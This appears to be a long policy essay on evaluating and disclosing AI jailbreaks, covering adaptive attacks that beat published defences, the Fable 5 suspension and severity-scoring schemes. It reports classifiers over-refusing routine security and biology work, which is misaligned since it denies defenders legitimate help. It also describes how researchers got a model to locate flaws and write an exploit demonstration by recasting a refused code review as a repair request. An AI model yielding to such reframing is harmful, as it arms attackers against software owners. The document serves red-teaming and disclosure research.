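The forecasts are narrower than "the chance that someone will jailbreak this model". To avoid sampling millions of answers, the researchers mostly measured the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword, which only approximates useful help. Calculating this requires the probabilities the model assigns to each piece of text, which many providers don't give outsiders. The method also assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, and that attackers don't change their approach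 when it fails. Anthropic has long since replaced the models in the experiment.

### Attackers who adapt

Real attackers change their approach, and this can overturn a good test result. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The researchers included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the rates were above 90% for most of them when attackers adapted to each defence.

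The attacks were not fundamentally new. An automated attacker proposed prompts, which were scored on how close they came to succeeding, and used the scores to improve its next prompts. One version trained the attacking model on the scores, another made new prompts from the most successful ones, and a third used the target model's internal calculations. The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand. The researchers themselves checked that the successful attacks hadn't merely exploited a flaw in the scoring.

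RPO, one of the jailbreak defences, adds text to the model's instructions. Its designers had optimised that text against known attacks. The adaptive attacks succeeded against it 96% or 98% of the time, depending on the method. A benchmark's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two prompt injection defences, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Human participants found 265 successful attacks on one and 178 on the other.

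The original tests mostly used previously published attacks, or general-purpose automated attacks not adjusted to the new defence. A defence can do well on such a test by blocking the style of attack it uses. Nasr and colleagues found that the defences based on added instructions made no measurable difference to which types of attack succeeded, so attackers could use the same general approaches that worked on the undefended models.

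Failure rates above 90% in these tests don't show that current commercial systems fail as often. The researchers tested each defence on its own, whereas companies combine several layers and can ban accounts. They also gave the attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how hard it was to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of ordinary processors can beat in 24 hours shouldn't count as secure in the way encryption is. A developer could reasonably accept a lower standard if 24 hours of attacks would trigger its monitoring. But a developer that reports only that a fixed list of attacks failed hasn't shown that its system meets even this lower standard.

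### The missing jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol

FAR.AI's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a well-designed search can find no jailbreaks in a system that experts have broken. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI warned that its result did not certify the model as safe and that it had deliberately held back some attacks. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, said on The Cognitive Revolution podcast (*Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*) that FAR.AI had deliberately not made the test as hard as possible.

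On 3 August 2026, five days after FAR.AI published its result, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that the most recent universal jailbreak of an advanced model had obtained help with cyber attacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. They don't say who found the jailbreak or when. It may have been older than FAR.AI's test, so their statement doesn't show that someone quickly succeeded where FAR.AI had failed.

They may have meant one of the universal cyber jailbreaks that AISI found before the launch, which OpenAI had already disclosed on 9 July. No post that AISI had listed by 26 October 2026 has a title about GPT-5.6's safeguards, so OpenAI's account is the most direct public record.

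AISI's and FAR.AI's results are compatible, because AISI could see the classifiers' outputs and adapt its attacks, while FAR.AI sent combinations it had assembled in advance. The system had also changed between the two tests. OpenAI had worked to block the jailbreaks AISI reported, and it said that by launch it had mitigated everything that four private testing organisations had found in more than a month of work. FAR.AI may therefore have tested a system for which no working universal jailbreak was publicly known.

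FAR.AI's result is still useful to a developer or customer worried about attackers who recombine familiar techniques, because two competing models failed the same test hundreds of times. It is much less reassuring about a skilled team that studies one system and adapts its attacks. To measure how much of the difference came from AISI's inside information, one could give two equally skilled teams the same number of hours on the same version of the system and show only one of them the classifiers' verdicts.

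## Can one reported jailbreak justify taking a model offline?

On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic switched it off for every user after the US government learned of a jailbreak and placed the model under export controls. One jailbreak is weak evidence of how often a system fails, but it can justify a suspension if it gives attackers a dangerous ability they couldn't get elsewhere. The public evidence doesn't show that this jailbreak gave attackers such an ability, although nobody has published the test that would rule it out.

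### From release to suspension and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 together with Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model but has fewer safeguards. Only a small group of trusted partners received Mythos 5, for use in defensive security work. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times about the Fable release and that officials had not objected.

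According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on the evening of 11 June. Its researchers had written a report on a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that at 1 p.m. on 12 June the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and a second model, citing a national security threat without giving details.

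At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it not to give either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, without a licence. US export rules treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, it disabled both models for everyone.

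On 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 to return to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement, according to a letter that Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman described for Reuters.

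### What the Amazon researchers found

The fullest public description of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic sent her the report and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report.

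In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems. When the researchers asked it to repair the code instead, it complied, and they took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris argues that this was not a bypass, because defenders find, fix and test flaws every day.

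Attackers could use the same output, though. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so a request for repairs can also locate weaknesses. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), people familiar with Amazon's concerns said they centred on "proofs of concept", short programs that show a flaw can be exploited. Anthropic confirms that Fable 5 wrote such code in one case. A script that tests a repair by triggering the original flaw does much the same thing, so Amazon and Moussouris may have been describing the same output in different words.

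After the relaunch, Anthropic published a list of what its cyber classifiers should block, and the Amazon findings fall into several of its categories:

- Fixing simple or already identified flaws is benign.
- Finding flaws that other models can also find is low-risk, although the classifiers block much of this work as a safety margin.
- Developing exploits is high-risk, and Anthropic intends to block it.

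By this standard, the one exploit demonstration was arguably a real failure, even if the exploit was simple. Moussouris's view that the model was working as intended fits the repairs better than the demonstration.

### What the government said

Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times. He cited laws allowing export controls on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence.

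David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave a fuller account the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks said he believed this after talking with people inside and outside government, so at least part of his account was second-hand. His post appears in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

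Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites a senior official who blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", and reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. That would be far more serious than what Moussouris described, but the article doesn't name the five companies or give an example of what they obtained. Axios reported only that at least five other companies had called officials, and they could have been calling about Amazon's finding. Anthropic understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak.

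| | Anthropic | Administration officials | Moussouris |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the jailbreak unlock? | Routine defensive work | The unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos, according to Sacks | Normal defensive work |
| Could other models do the same? | Yes | No other model reached the level of Mythos, according to one official | Yes |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | It received no details and never refused a fix, according to a source close to the company | It refused to fix or withdraw the model | No first-hand account |
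| What evidence is public? | A summary of tests on weaker models | No test results | A description of Amazon's report |

The disagreement over whether Anthropic refused comes partly from treating two requests, to withdraw the model and to fix the jailbreak, as one. Accounts from both sides suggest that Anthropic resisted withdrawing the model voluntarily. Whether it also refused to fix the jailbreak is disputed, and it could hardly have fixed a problem that nobody had explained to it.

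In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). He also said the letter had not needed a review by other departments. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department. S&P Global's account of the hearing contains no findings from such an analysis.

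The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. A jailbreak of Fable 5 doesn't explain why officials also restricted Mythos 5, which the public couldn't use. The news site Semafor reported that the White House also suspected a China-linked group of having gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he referred to the models' "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, diversion means technology reaching people who aren't supposed to have it. The suspension therefore doesn't clearly show how the government would treat a jailbreak alone.

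### Could weaker models do the same?

Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models found the same flaws, among them Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and its own Claude Opus 4.8. It reports that all eight models it tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model in the test. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the day of the order, Anthropic had already said that other public models could find the flaws without a jailbreak.

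This is the right kind of comparison, because withdrawing a model protects people only from what attackers can't do with other tools. About 100 security professionals made a similar argument in an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook. They wrote that existing models, including Chinese ones, could review code in the same way. Moussouris noted that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report, so the letter is useful evidence about other models but not about what the researchers found.

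However, Anthropic's comparison is limited because the flaws were already public or deliberately planted, and Anthropic called those it had seen relatively simple. If a jailbroken Fable 5 and an older model both found ten out of ten easy flaws, the jailbreak could have unlocked only routine repairs, or it could have unlocked everything Mythos can do, since Mythos would find the easy flaws too.

Testing the jailbreak on harder code would distinguish the two possibilities. A tester could collect 20 flaws that Mythos 5 finds and older models miss, then try the jailbreak on Fable 5 with the same code. Anthropic's description would look right if Fable 5 found only one of the flaws, and Sacks's would if it found 18. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but doesn't describe such a test in its account.

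The public already had other evidence of Fable 5's weaknesses. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites Anthropic's disclosure in the Fable 5 model card that AISI had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours. AISI extended it to agentic tasks within days. Anthropic did not consider this a universal jailbreak, but it is probably better evidence that attackers could get dangerous help than a set of easy repairs is.

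### What the new classifier fixed

Anthropic said its new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, which answers the question of whether the technique still works when replayed. In the remaining cases, the company said, the model might give information too vague to help an attacker. The answer would be more precise if Anthropic had also published the number of attempts and how it defined a case.

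The company published no test of variants of the original request. Variants matter here because the request looked like ordinary maintenance, which programmers describe in many ways. A classifier broad enough to catch most variants would also interfere with more programmers' work.

The evidence from searches for new jailbreaks is mixed. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Without CAISI's methods or numbers, readers can't tell whether it searched for new jailbreaks, replayed the old one or did both. In late July, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that FAR.AI had searched the relaunched system and found no universal jailbreak. But Anthropic says Amazon's workaround was narrow, and one that narrow would not have counted as universal, so there could be others like it.

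CAISI's favourable view of the old safeguards is awkward for its parent department, which suspended the model while those safeguards were in place. CAISI may have based its view on test results that officials didn't yet have on 12 June, or the strength of the safeguards may not have been officials' main concern.

The new classifier may also have done little to keep attackers from getting the help described in Amazon's report. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic had found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws and write the same demonstration. The classifier substantially reduces the risk only if the technique would have got more help from Fable 5 on harder code.

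The classifier also increased over-refusal during routine coding and debugging, although Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. The 99% figure suggests that a classifier can block the technique, but the increase in over-refusal supports her prediction about defenders.

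In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris adds that the burden falls mostly on organisations that will never qualify for Mythos. She also argues that other US developers now have a reason to block too much, because they want to avoid export controls themselves. This seems plausible, but she offers no measurements of other companies' models.

### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

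In June, developers and officials had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was, which was part of the trouble. Anthropic began work on a common standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early draft soon after Fable 5 returned. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

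An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes.

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. Unreliable output lowers the score, because the attacker then needs expertise to pick out what works.
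- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill in using language models someone needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps secret gets 0.

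The assessor adds the scores to get a provisional level, then can use judgement to raise it but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include that one output is extremely dangerous, that no fix will be available soon, or that attackers could combine the jailbreak with another. If the capability gain is 0, the assessor stops scoring and rates the finding CJS-0, however broad, easy or public the technique is.

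Because the scores are added, a jailbreak with a capability gain of 4 and zeros elsewhere gets the same total as one that scores 1 on every axis. The first might give experts a dangerous new ability against a single target, while the second gives a little help with several things. Raising the level can correct for this, but the rating then depends on someone's judgement in the cases where companies and governments are likely to disagree.

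Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging component, which became public in December 2021. In Anthropic's hypothetical, someone at that time jailbroke a model and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could. The jailbreak would have received a more serious rating because the capability gain would have been high.

Now suppose that someone uses a jailbreak to make a present-day model find Log4Shell. The model does the same thing in both cases, but every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is 0 and the finding is CJS-0. A severity rating therefore needs a date, as does the result of a jailbreak test.

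By the same reasoning, the Amazon finding would be at or near the bottom of the scale if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. If the technique instead gave access to the full abilities of Mythos, as officials claimed, the capability gain would be at or near the maximum, and the breadth would probably be high too. Using the scale wouldn't have been enough to end the dispute in June, but both sides would have seen that they needed the comparison on harder code, which could have ended it.

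Measuring severity against existing tools also creates a problem across the industry. If one company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of other companies' models become less severe on this scale, because attackers could get the same help from the weak one. Each rating would be accurate even though the total risk would have increased. Developers might also feel less pressure to fix their own systems.

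Anthropic also has an interest in the design. Its defence in June was that weaker models could do the same, and its draft makes that the first and decisive criterion. The criterion is sensible, but its application would be more credible if it were done by an independent body, such as the one Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose.

### Rival scales

On 26 June, four days before Anthropic outlined its criteria, CNAS proposed assessing jailbreaks on four axes: universality (how many requests and domains the jailbreak covers), depth (whether it works in one exchange, a conversation or a long agentic task), unlocks (how dangerous the resulting help is) and diffusion (how many people can obtain or reproduce it). Depth is a useful addition because a long attack needs a jailbreak that keeps working.

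The company 0din, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, scores them from 0 to 10 with its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*. The formula is

10 × (0.25 × *V* + 0.15 × *M* + 0.3 × *R* + 0.3 × *F*),

where *V* is the share of developers whose models the jailbreak affects, *M* the share of models, *R* the share of subjects and *F* the average quality of the answers. In 0din's example, a jailbreak affects three of five developers and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and gets answers of 80% quality. It scores 6.95.

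| What the scale considers | CJS draft | CNAS | JEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help beyond what other tools provide | Capability gain | Part of unlocks | No |
| Range of tasks or subjects | Breadth | Universality | *R* |
| Long conversations and agentic tasks | No separate axis | Depth | No |
| Number of models affected | No | No separate axis | *V* and *M* |
| Quality of the answers | Part of capability gain | No separate axis | *F* |
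| Effort needed to mount an attack | Ease of weaponization | No | No |
| How easily others can get the technique | Discoverability | Diffusion | No |

When a jailbreak works on more models, its JEF score rises, but its score under the CJS draft can fall. With *R* and *F* as in 0din's example, a jailbreak that affects only one of the five developers and one of the ten models has a JEF score of 5.05, while one that affects all of them scores 8.4. On the CJS scale, a jailbreak that gets the same help from every model may have a low capability gain, because attackers don't need any particular model.

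Both results make sense because 0din wants to know which technique threatens the most systems, whereas Anthropic wants to know how much danger a jailbreak of one system adds. Anthropic's question is more relevant to deciding whether to withdraw a single model. JEF's standard tests also couldn't have rated the Amazon finding, because they cover illegal drugs, a nerve agent, anthrax and the copying of a novel, but not cyber attacks.

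In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes. Wider use of a common scale would make developers' statements easier to interpret. For example, when Anthropic said that it had no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of Fable 5.1, it presumably meant the top level of a scale like this one. If so, its statement did not rule out that someone had found a high-severity jailbreak.

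### From a severity score to a decision

A severity score alone isn't enough to decide how to respond to a jailbreak. In software security, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates how severe a flaw is, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely attackers are to use it soon, and a method called SSVC helps organisations decide how quickly to act. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws lessons from all three. Anthropic's draft mainly covers severity. The company promises to start mitigating the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, but it doesn't say when it would withdraw a model.

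Officials sometimes have to decide before anyone has confirmed anything. If *p* is the probability that a jailbreak is as dangerous as they fear, *H* the daily harm that a suspension would prevent if it is, and *C* the daily cost of the suspension, then suspending the model is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > *C*.

Suppose suspending a model would cost $5 million and would prevent $200 million of harm if the jailbreak report is right. The suspension makes sense if the report has more than a 2.5% chance of being right, and a single credible report could meet that threshold even if it is probably wrong. But the harm estimate should include only harm that attackers couldn't cause with another model, so it is close to zero if weaker models are just as useful to them. New tests should also change the estimated chance that the report is right, so a suspension that made sense for a day may not make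 sense for two weeks.

On these terms, a short pause in June is easier to defend than the order itself. Amazon was a credible source, and Mythos had exceptional cyber abilities. But Anthropic said it received no details to investigate, and it had evidence about weaker models on the first day. The export order also cut off defenders who were using the models to find and repair flaws, which is part of *C*.

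CNAS recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency set up a permanent process to reproduce reported jailbreaks and their variants, test them on other companies' models and rate their severity. The government could then match its response to the risk, from requiring a fix to limiting access to verified users, and cut off public access only in serious cases.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 is an example of how limited access can work. In late June, the company delayed the full public launch at the government's request and gave the model only to vetted partners, as Thomas and colleagues reported. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks before the July launch. They were broader than anything publicly documented for Fable 5 in June, but OpenAI could work on fixing them before millions of people were using the model.

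Anthropic warned that almost all new releases would stop if the government required every developer to withdraw models over narrow jailbreaks. AISI's record supports this, since by December 2025 its experts had jailbroken every system they had tested. A rule that any reported jailbreak justifies taking a model offline would therefore keep every advanced model off the market, including the hardest to break.

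## What do published evaluations leave out?

Outsiders couldn't settle the dispute over Fable 5, partly because nobody had published a test of the jailbreak on harder code. Many jailbreak reports have similar gaps. They may omit the number of attempts, the testers' budget, which system they attacked and when, which safeguards were on, or how often the judge was wrong. They may also leave out refusals of harmless requests, failed attacks, how long the developer took to fix a problem, and the results of retesting.

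Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable setups can make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly. A complete report lets readers see which of these problems a test has, though it doesn't fix them.

### How each gap changes the conclusion

Anthropic said that its new classifier stopped the technique Amazon reported in over 99% of cases, but did not say how many attempts it tested. "Over 99%" could describe 150 attempts with no successes or 10,000 attempts with 50 successes. In the first case, the true success rate could be as high as 2.5% by Wilson's method, and at that rate an attacker making 50 independent attempts would have about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once. In the second case, the upper limit would be about 0.7%, and the attacker's chance would be about 30%.

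Evaluations are also hard to interpret when they omit the time spent on testing. Without knowing how many hours AISI spent on each round of testing GPT-5.6, readers can't tell whether the system was becoming harder to break.

FAR.AI's technical report is a good example of how to report the exact system and date. Timm and colleagues give the test week and reasoning level for each model. They attacked Gemini 3.1 Pro two weeks before the other three systems on the leaderboard. They also ran the first screening of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium reasoning, and of Gemini and Grok at high. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so readers who know these settings can rule them out as the reason Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did better.

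Details about the AI system are often lost before anyone writes a report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI products. Developers said they need the model, its version, the access route and the user's location to fix a flaw. Most of the 12 reporting systems ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box. If a report lists the model only as "Claude" and the developer can't reproduce the jailbreak, the developer may have already fixed the weakness or may be testing a different product.

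An evaluation can make a model look much safer than it is if it doesn't report which safeguards were on. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)* about developers who publish results only for models with safeguards applied, because someone may later find a jailbreak that gets past them. SecureBio therefore asks developers for a version close to the one they will release and another without safety filters or safety training. It found a serious weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra only because it tested one configuration with the biology classifiers off.

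A judge's error rates can change how two harm domains compare. On human-labelled answers, FAR.AI's judge missed 33% of real jailbreaks in biology and 11.4% in cyber. Suppose it reported a 60% success rate in both domains and wrongly counted 2% of failures as successes. The true rates would then be about 89% in biology and 67% in cyber. Readers can't correct Cisco's success rates in this way because its study gives no such error rates.

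FAR.AI's test contains only harmful requests, so it doesn't measure how often a system blocks harmless requests. When Timm and colleagues attacked Fable 5 in July, its classifiers were still blocking almost all biology requests, even harmless ones. The absence of universal biology jailbreaks may therefore reflect how little biology the system would discuss as much as how well it recognised danger. Anthropic says that Fable 5's cyber classifiers also still block "a large fraction" of low-risk security work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, but it gives no percentage.

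Reports of successful jailbreaks, on the other hand, often omit failed attacks. For example, FAR.AI reported that an old jailbreak worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but not how many others it had tried. If it tried only this one, old jailbreaks probably work on the model quite often, but if this was the fortieth, DeepSeek had blocked nearly all of them. The short time FAR.AI needed suggests that it tried only a few.

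Few reports give the time a developer took to fix a jailbreak. This matters because attackers can keep using a known jailbreak until it is fixed. SecureBio's dated account of its work on GPT-6.2 Astra is an exception. For Fable 5, outsiders can't tell whether the fix took two days or two weeks, because export controls kept the model offline until 30 June and the new classifier was already running when it returned on 1 July. A company that takes 60 days to fix each jailbreak and one that takes two can both truthfully say that they fixed every jailbreak they knew about.

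Results after a fix are just as scarce. Timm and colleagues sent the companies an unredacted report before publication so that they could improve their security. The published counts therefore describe systems that the companies may since have repaired. FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard when major new models come out, so it might never record repairs to existing models, and developers that make none might never have to explain why.

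### Why the information is missing

Some of it exists, but the people who have it can't publish it or have nowhere to send it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reviewed the options open to outside researchers in August 2026:

| Developer | Where an outsider could report a jailbreak | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Bug bounty, for accepted participants | Confidentiality agreement that still applies after a fix |
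| Anthropic, for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Programme open to anyone | No confidentiality agreement and no payment |
| OpenAI, for the same kinds of weapons | Bug bounty, for accepted participants | Confidentiality agreement covering prompts, answers and findings |
| Google | Feedback button or legal form inside the product | No promise of action |
| xAI | An email address | None stated |

The confidentiality terms help explain two of the gaps: how long developers take to fix a jailbreak and whether the fix works. The people best placed to publish this information have often promised not to. For example, if a participant in Anthropic's weapons bounty reported a jailbreak in March and found in June that it still worked, they would need permission to say so. It is also unclear whether people bound by these terms may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness.

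Developers grade the severity of findings themselves, which adds to the problem. FAR.AI has contacts at most of the large companies and tests models for several of them, but according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, developers still dispute the severity of what it finds and alone decide the timetable for fixes. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so this is one side's account, and outsiders can't check it because neither the findings nor the grading criteria are public.

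Without a proper channel, a report can get only an automated reply, as Barton-Cooper's October 2025 report to xAI did. xAI's bounty programme excludes problems with the model's answers and directs people to the email address he used.

Governments have also had to rely on improvised channels. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* notes that officials heard concerns about Fable 5's safeguards informally. With an established process, Anthropic might have received the details of Amazon's finding before it was ordered to restrict its models.

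The most obvious reason for developers to withhold information is that a published jailbreak helps attackers until the developer has stopped it, and perhaps afterwards, since people can reword it or try it on other models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this. FAR.AI, an independent tester, redacted its own report out of the same concern and gives the full version only to governments, developers and established researchers who ask for it. AISI adds that some details of safeguards are commercially sensitive and needn't be shared with everyone.

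Google gives a different reason for not running a disclosure programme for jailbreaks, saying that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on the reporting tools in its products. Its separate bug programme accepts some attacks that use prompts, but Longpre and colleagues found that it sends reports of harmful content elsewhere. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the in-product tools, they could mark an answer as unsafe but couldn't explain the method that produced it. They also dispute that fixes take so long, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

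Both sides have evidence for their view. Anthropic had a classifier for Amazon's technique within three weeks. But AISI kept finding new jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 after OpenAI had dealt with the old ones, which supports Google's view that lasting robustness takes longer. Parts of a problem can be urgent even if solving it takes years. A company that learns of a working jailbreak can block it while continuing the longer work, but only if the report reaches the right team.

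Legal risk may also contribute. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer's written record of a danger could later help people suing the developer for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that this gives companies a reason to leave reports unanswered, though they have no direct evidence that it explains xAI's silence. Haste is a more ordinary cause. McCaslin and colleagues point out that companies write their model reports on tight commercial schedules, with several teams involved.

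Details missing from a public report may still have been shared outside the company. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), several developers share many details of their evaluations privately, for example with national AI safety institutes.

These reasons justify withholding prompts and harmful answers, but they don't explain most of the gaps. An attacker learns almost nothing useful from the number of attempts, the test date or the judge's error rate. The time to fix is riskier to publish, because an attacker who knows that a company takes two months to respond can tell how long a stolen jailbreak will keep working. Publishing an average once or twice a year would avoid most of that risk.

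### Better channels for reporting

Anthropic's cyber programme is the most open of the current channels, and it lets researchers tell other affected developers about a jailbreak. The company set it up after the June suspension, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that outside pressure, more than the size of the risk, explains why cyber jailbreaks have an open channel and biological ones don't. Another possible explanation is that defenders can use details of a software attack to protect themselves, while instructions for a pathogen offer the public much less. That is a reason to withhold the instructions, but a researcher could still report that a biology jailbreak existed and when it stopped working without revealing any.

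A researcher whose jailbreak works on many models has to contact each developer. In the survey by Longpre and colleagues, the reporting forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. Their tool, FLARE-AI, lets someone send a single form with six required questions to several developers, security agencies and databases. It doesn't store reports by default, because a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

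FLARE-AI, a tool for reporting AI flaws, launched as a demonstration in July 2026. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, say that reports went only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. One partner is CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. The university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes plans to connect the tool to the centre's disclosure process and issue standard identifiers for AI flaws. The researchers haven't yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes, and the tool can't make a developer respond.

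Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a third-party clearinghouse that would take on more of this work. It would accept reports all year. Researchers could publish their findings after a limited period for repairs, and the clearinghouse would publish statistics, including how long fixes took for each model. This would fill a gap that no single researcher can. *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, by Myers, describes an earlier proposal for a Disclosure Coordination Center with a similar purpose.

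In August the clearinghouse was still only a proposal. It would need copies of working jailbreaks, so it would be a target for theft. It would have to decide when a jailbreak counts as fixed. Software companies can usually release a patch that removes a flaw, but an AI developer may block one jailbreak while dozens of variants still work. The clearinghouse would also depend on developers' cooperation. Several, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already have an agreement to share information through the Frontier Model Forum, but the public doesn't know how much they use it.

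### Reporting standards

Reporting standards make published results easier to interpret. STREAM, a checklist of 28 criteria by McCaslin and colleagues, is the best developed. Among other things, it asks for the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty and whether anyone compared an automated judge with human graders. If details are too dangerous to publish, the developer gives them to an independent third party and includes a statement from that party in the report.

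This would close several of the gaps, but STREAM's first version covers tests of what a model can do in chemistry and biology, not red-teaming. It therefore has no criteria for an attacker's budget, failed attacks or the time a fix takes. It also assesses only the quality of the report, so a developer could score well by describing a weak test in full.

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the AI governance research group GovAI, comes closer to what jailbreak tests need. It covers only biology, and recommends that developers publish how easily people can bypass their safeguards, how the model performs when they do, and how often it blocks harmless requests. It also recommends that developers report results separately for each major version of the product and explain how they reassess their safeguards after new findings.

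ISED, a Canadian government department, gives more general guidance in *What information should AI evaluators share?* It says that evaluators should disclose enough for others to judge a test's quality and, where feasible, repeat it. MLCommons (2026) has published a narrower method for making tests of single-message jailbreaks reproducible. The method doesn't cover agents or conversations with multiple messages.

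### What the rules require after release

No rule described here requires a developer to publish a new jailbreak test after each fix. Most large developers have written their own safety policies, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares 12 of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine included commitments about when or how often to evaluate models, but those commitments don't necessarily require developers to publish the results.

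In the European Union, developers can sign a Code of Practice that sets out how to meet their duties under the AI Act. A template by METR (2025) for companies following the Code has sections on how well safeguards work, monitoring after release, independent external assessors and updates to the model report. Under the Code, outside evaluators should also get "appropriate" access, but the Code doesn't specify what that means in practice. One company could let them attack the full product for a month and see the classifiers' verdicts, while another could offer a few days of ordinary access.

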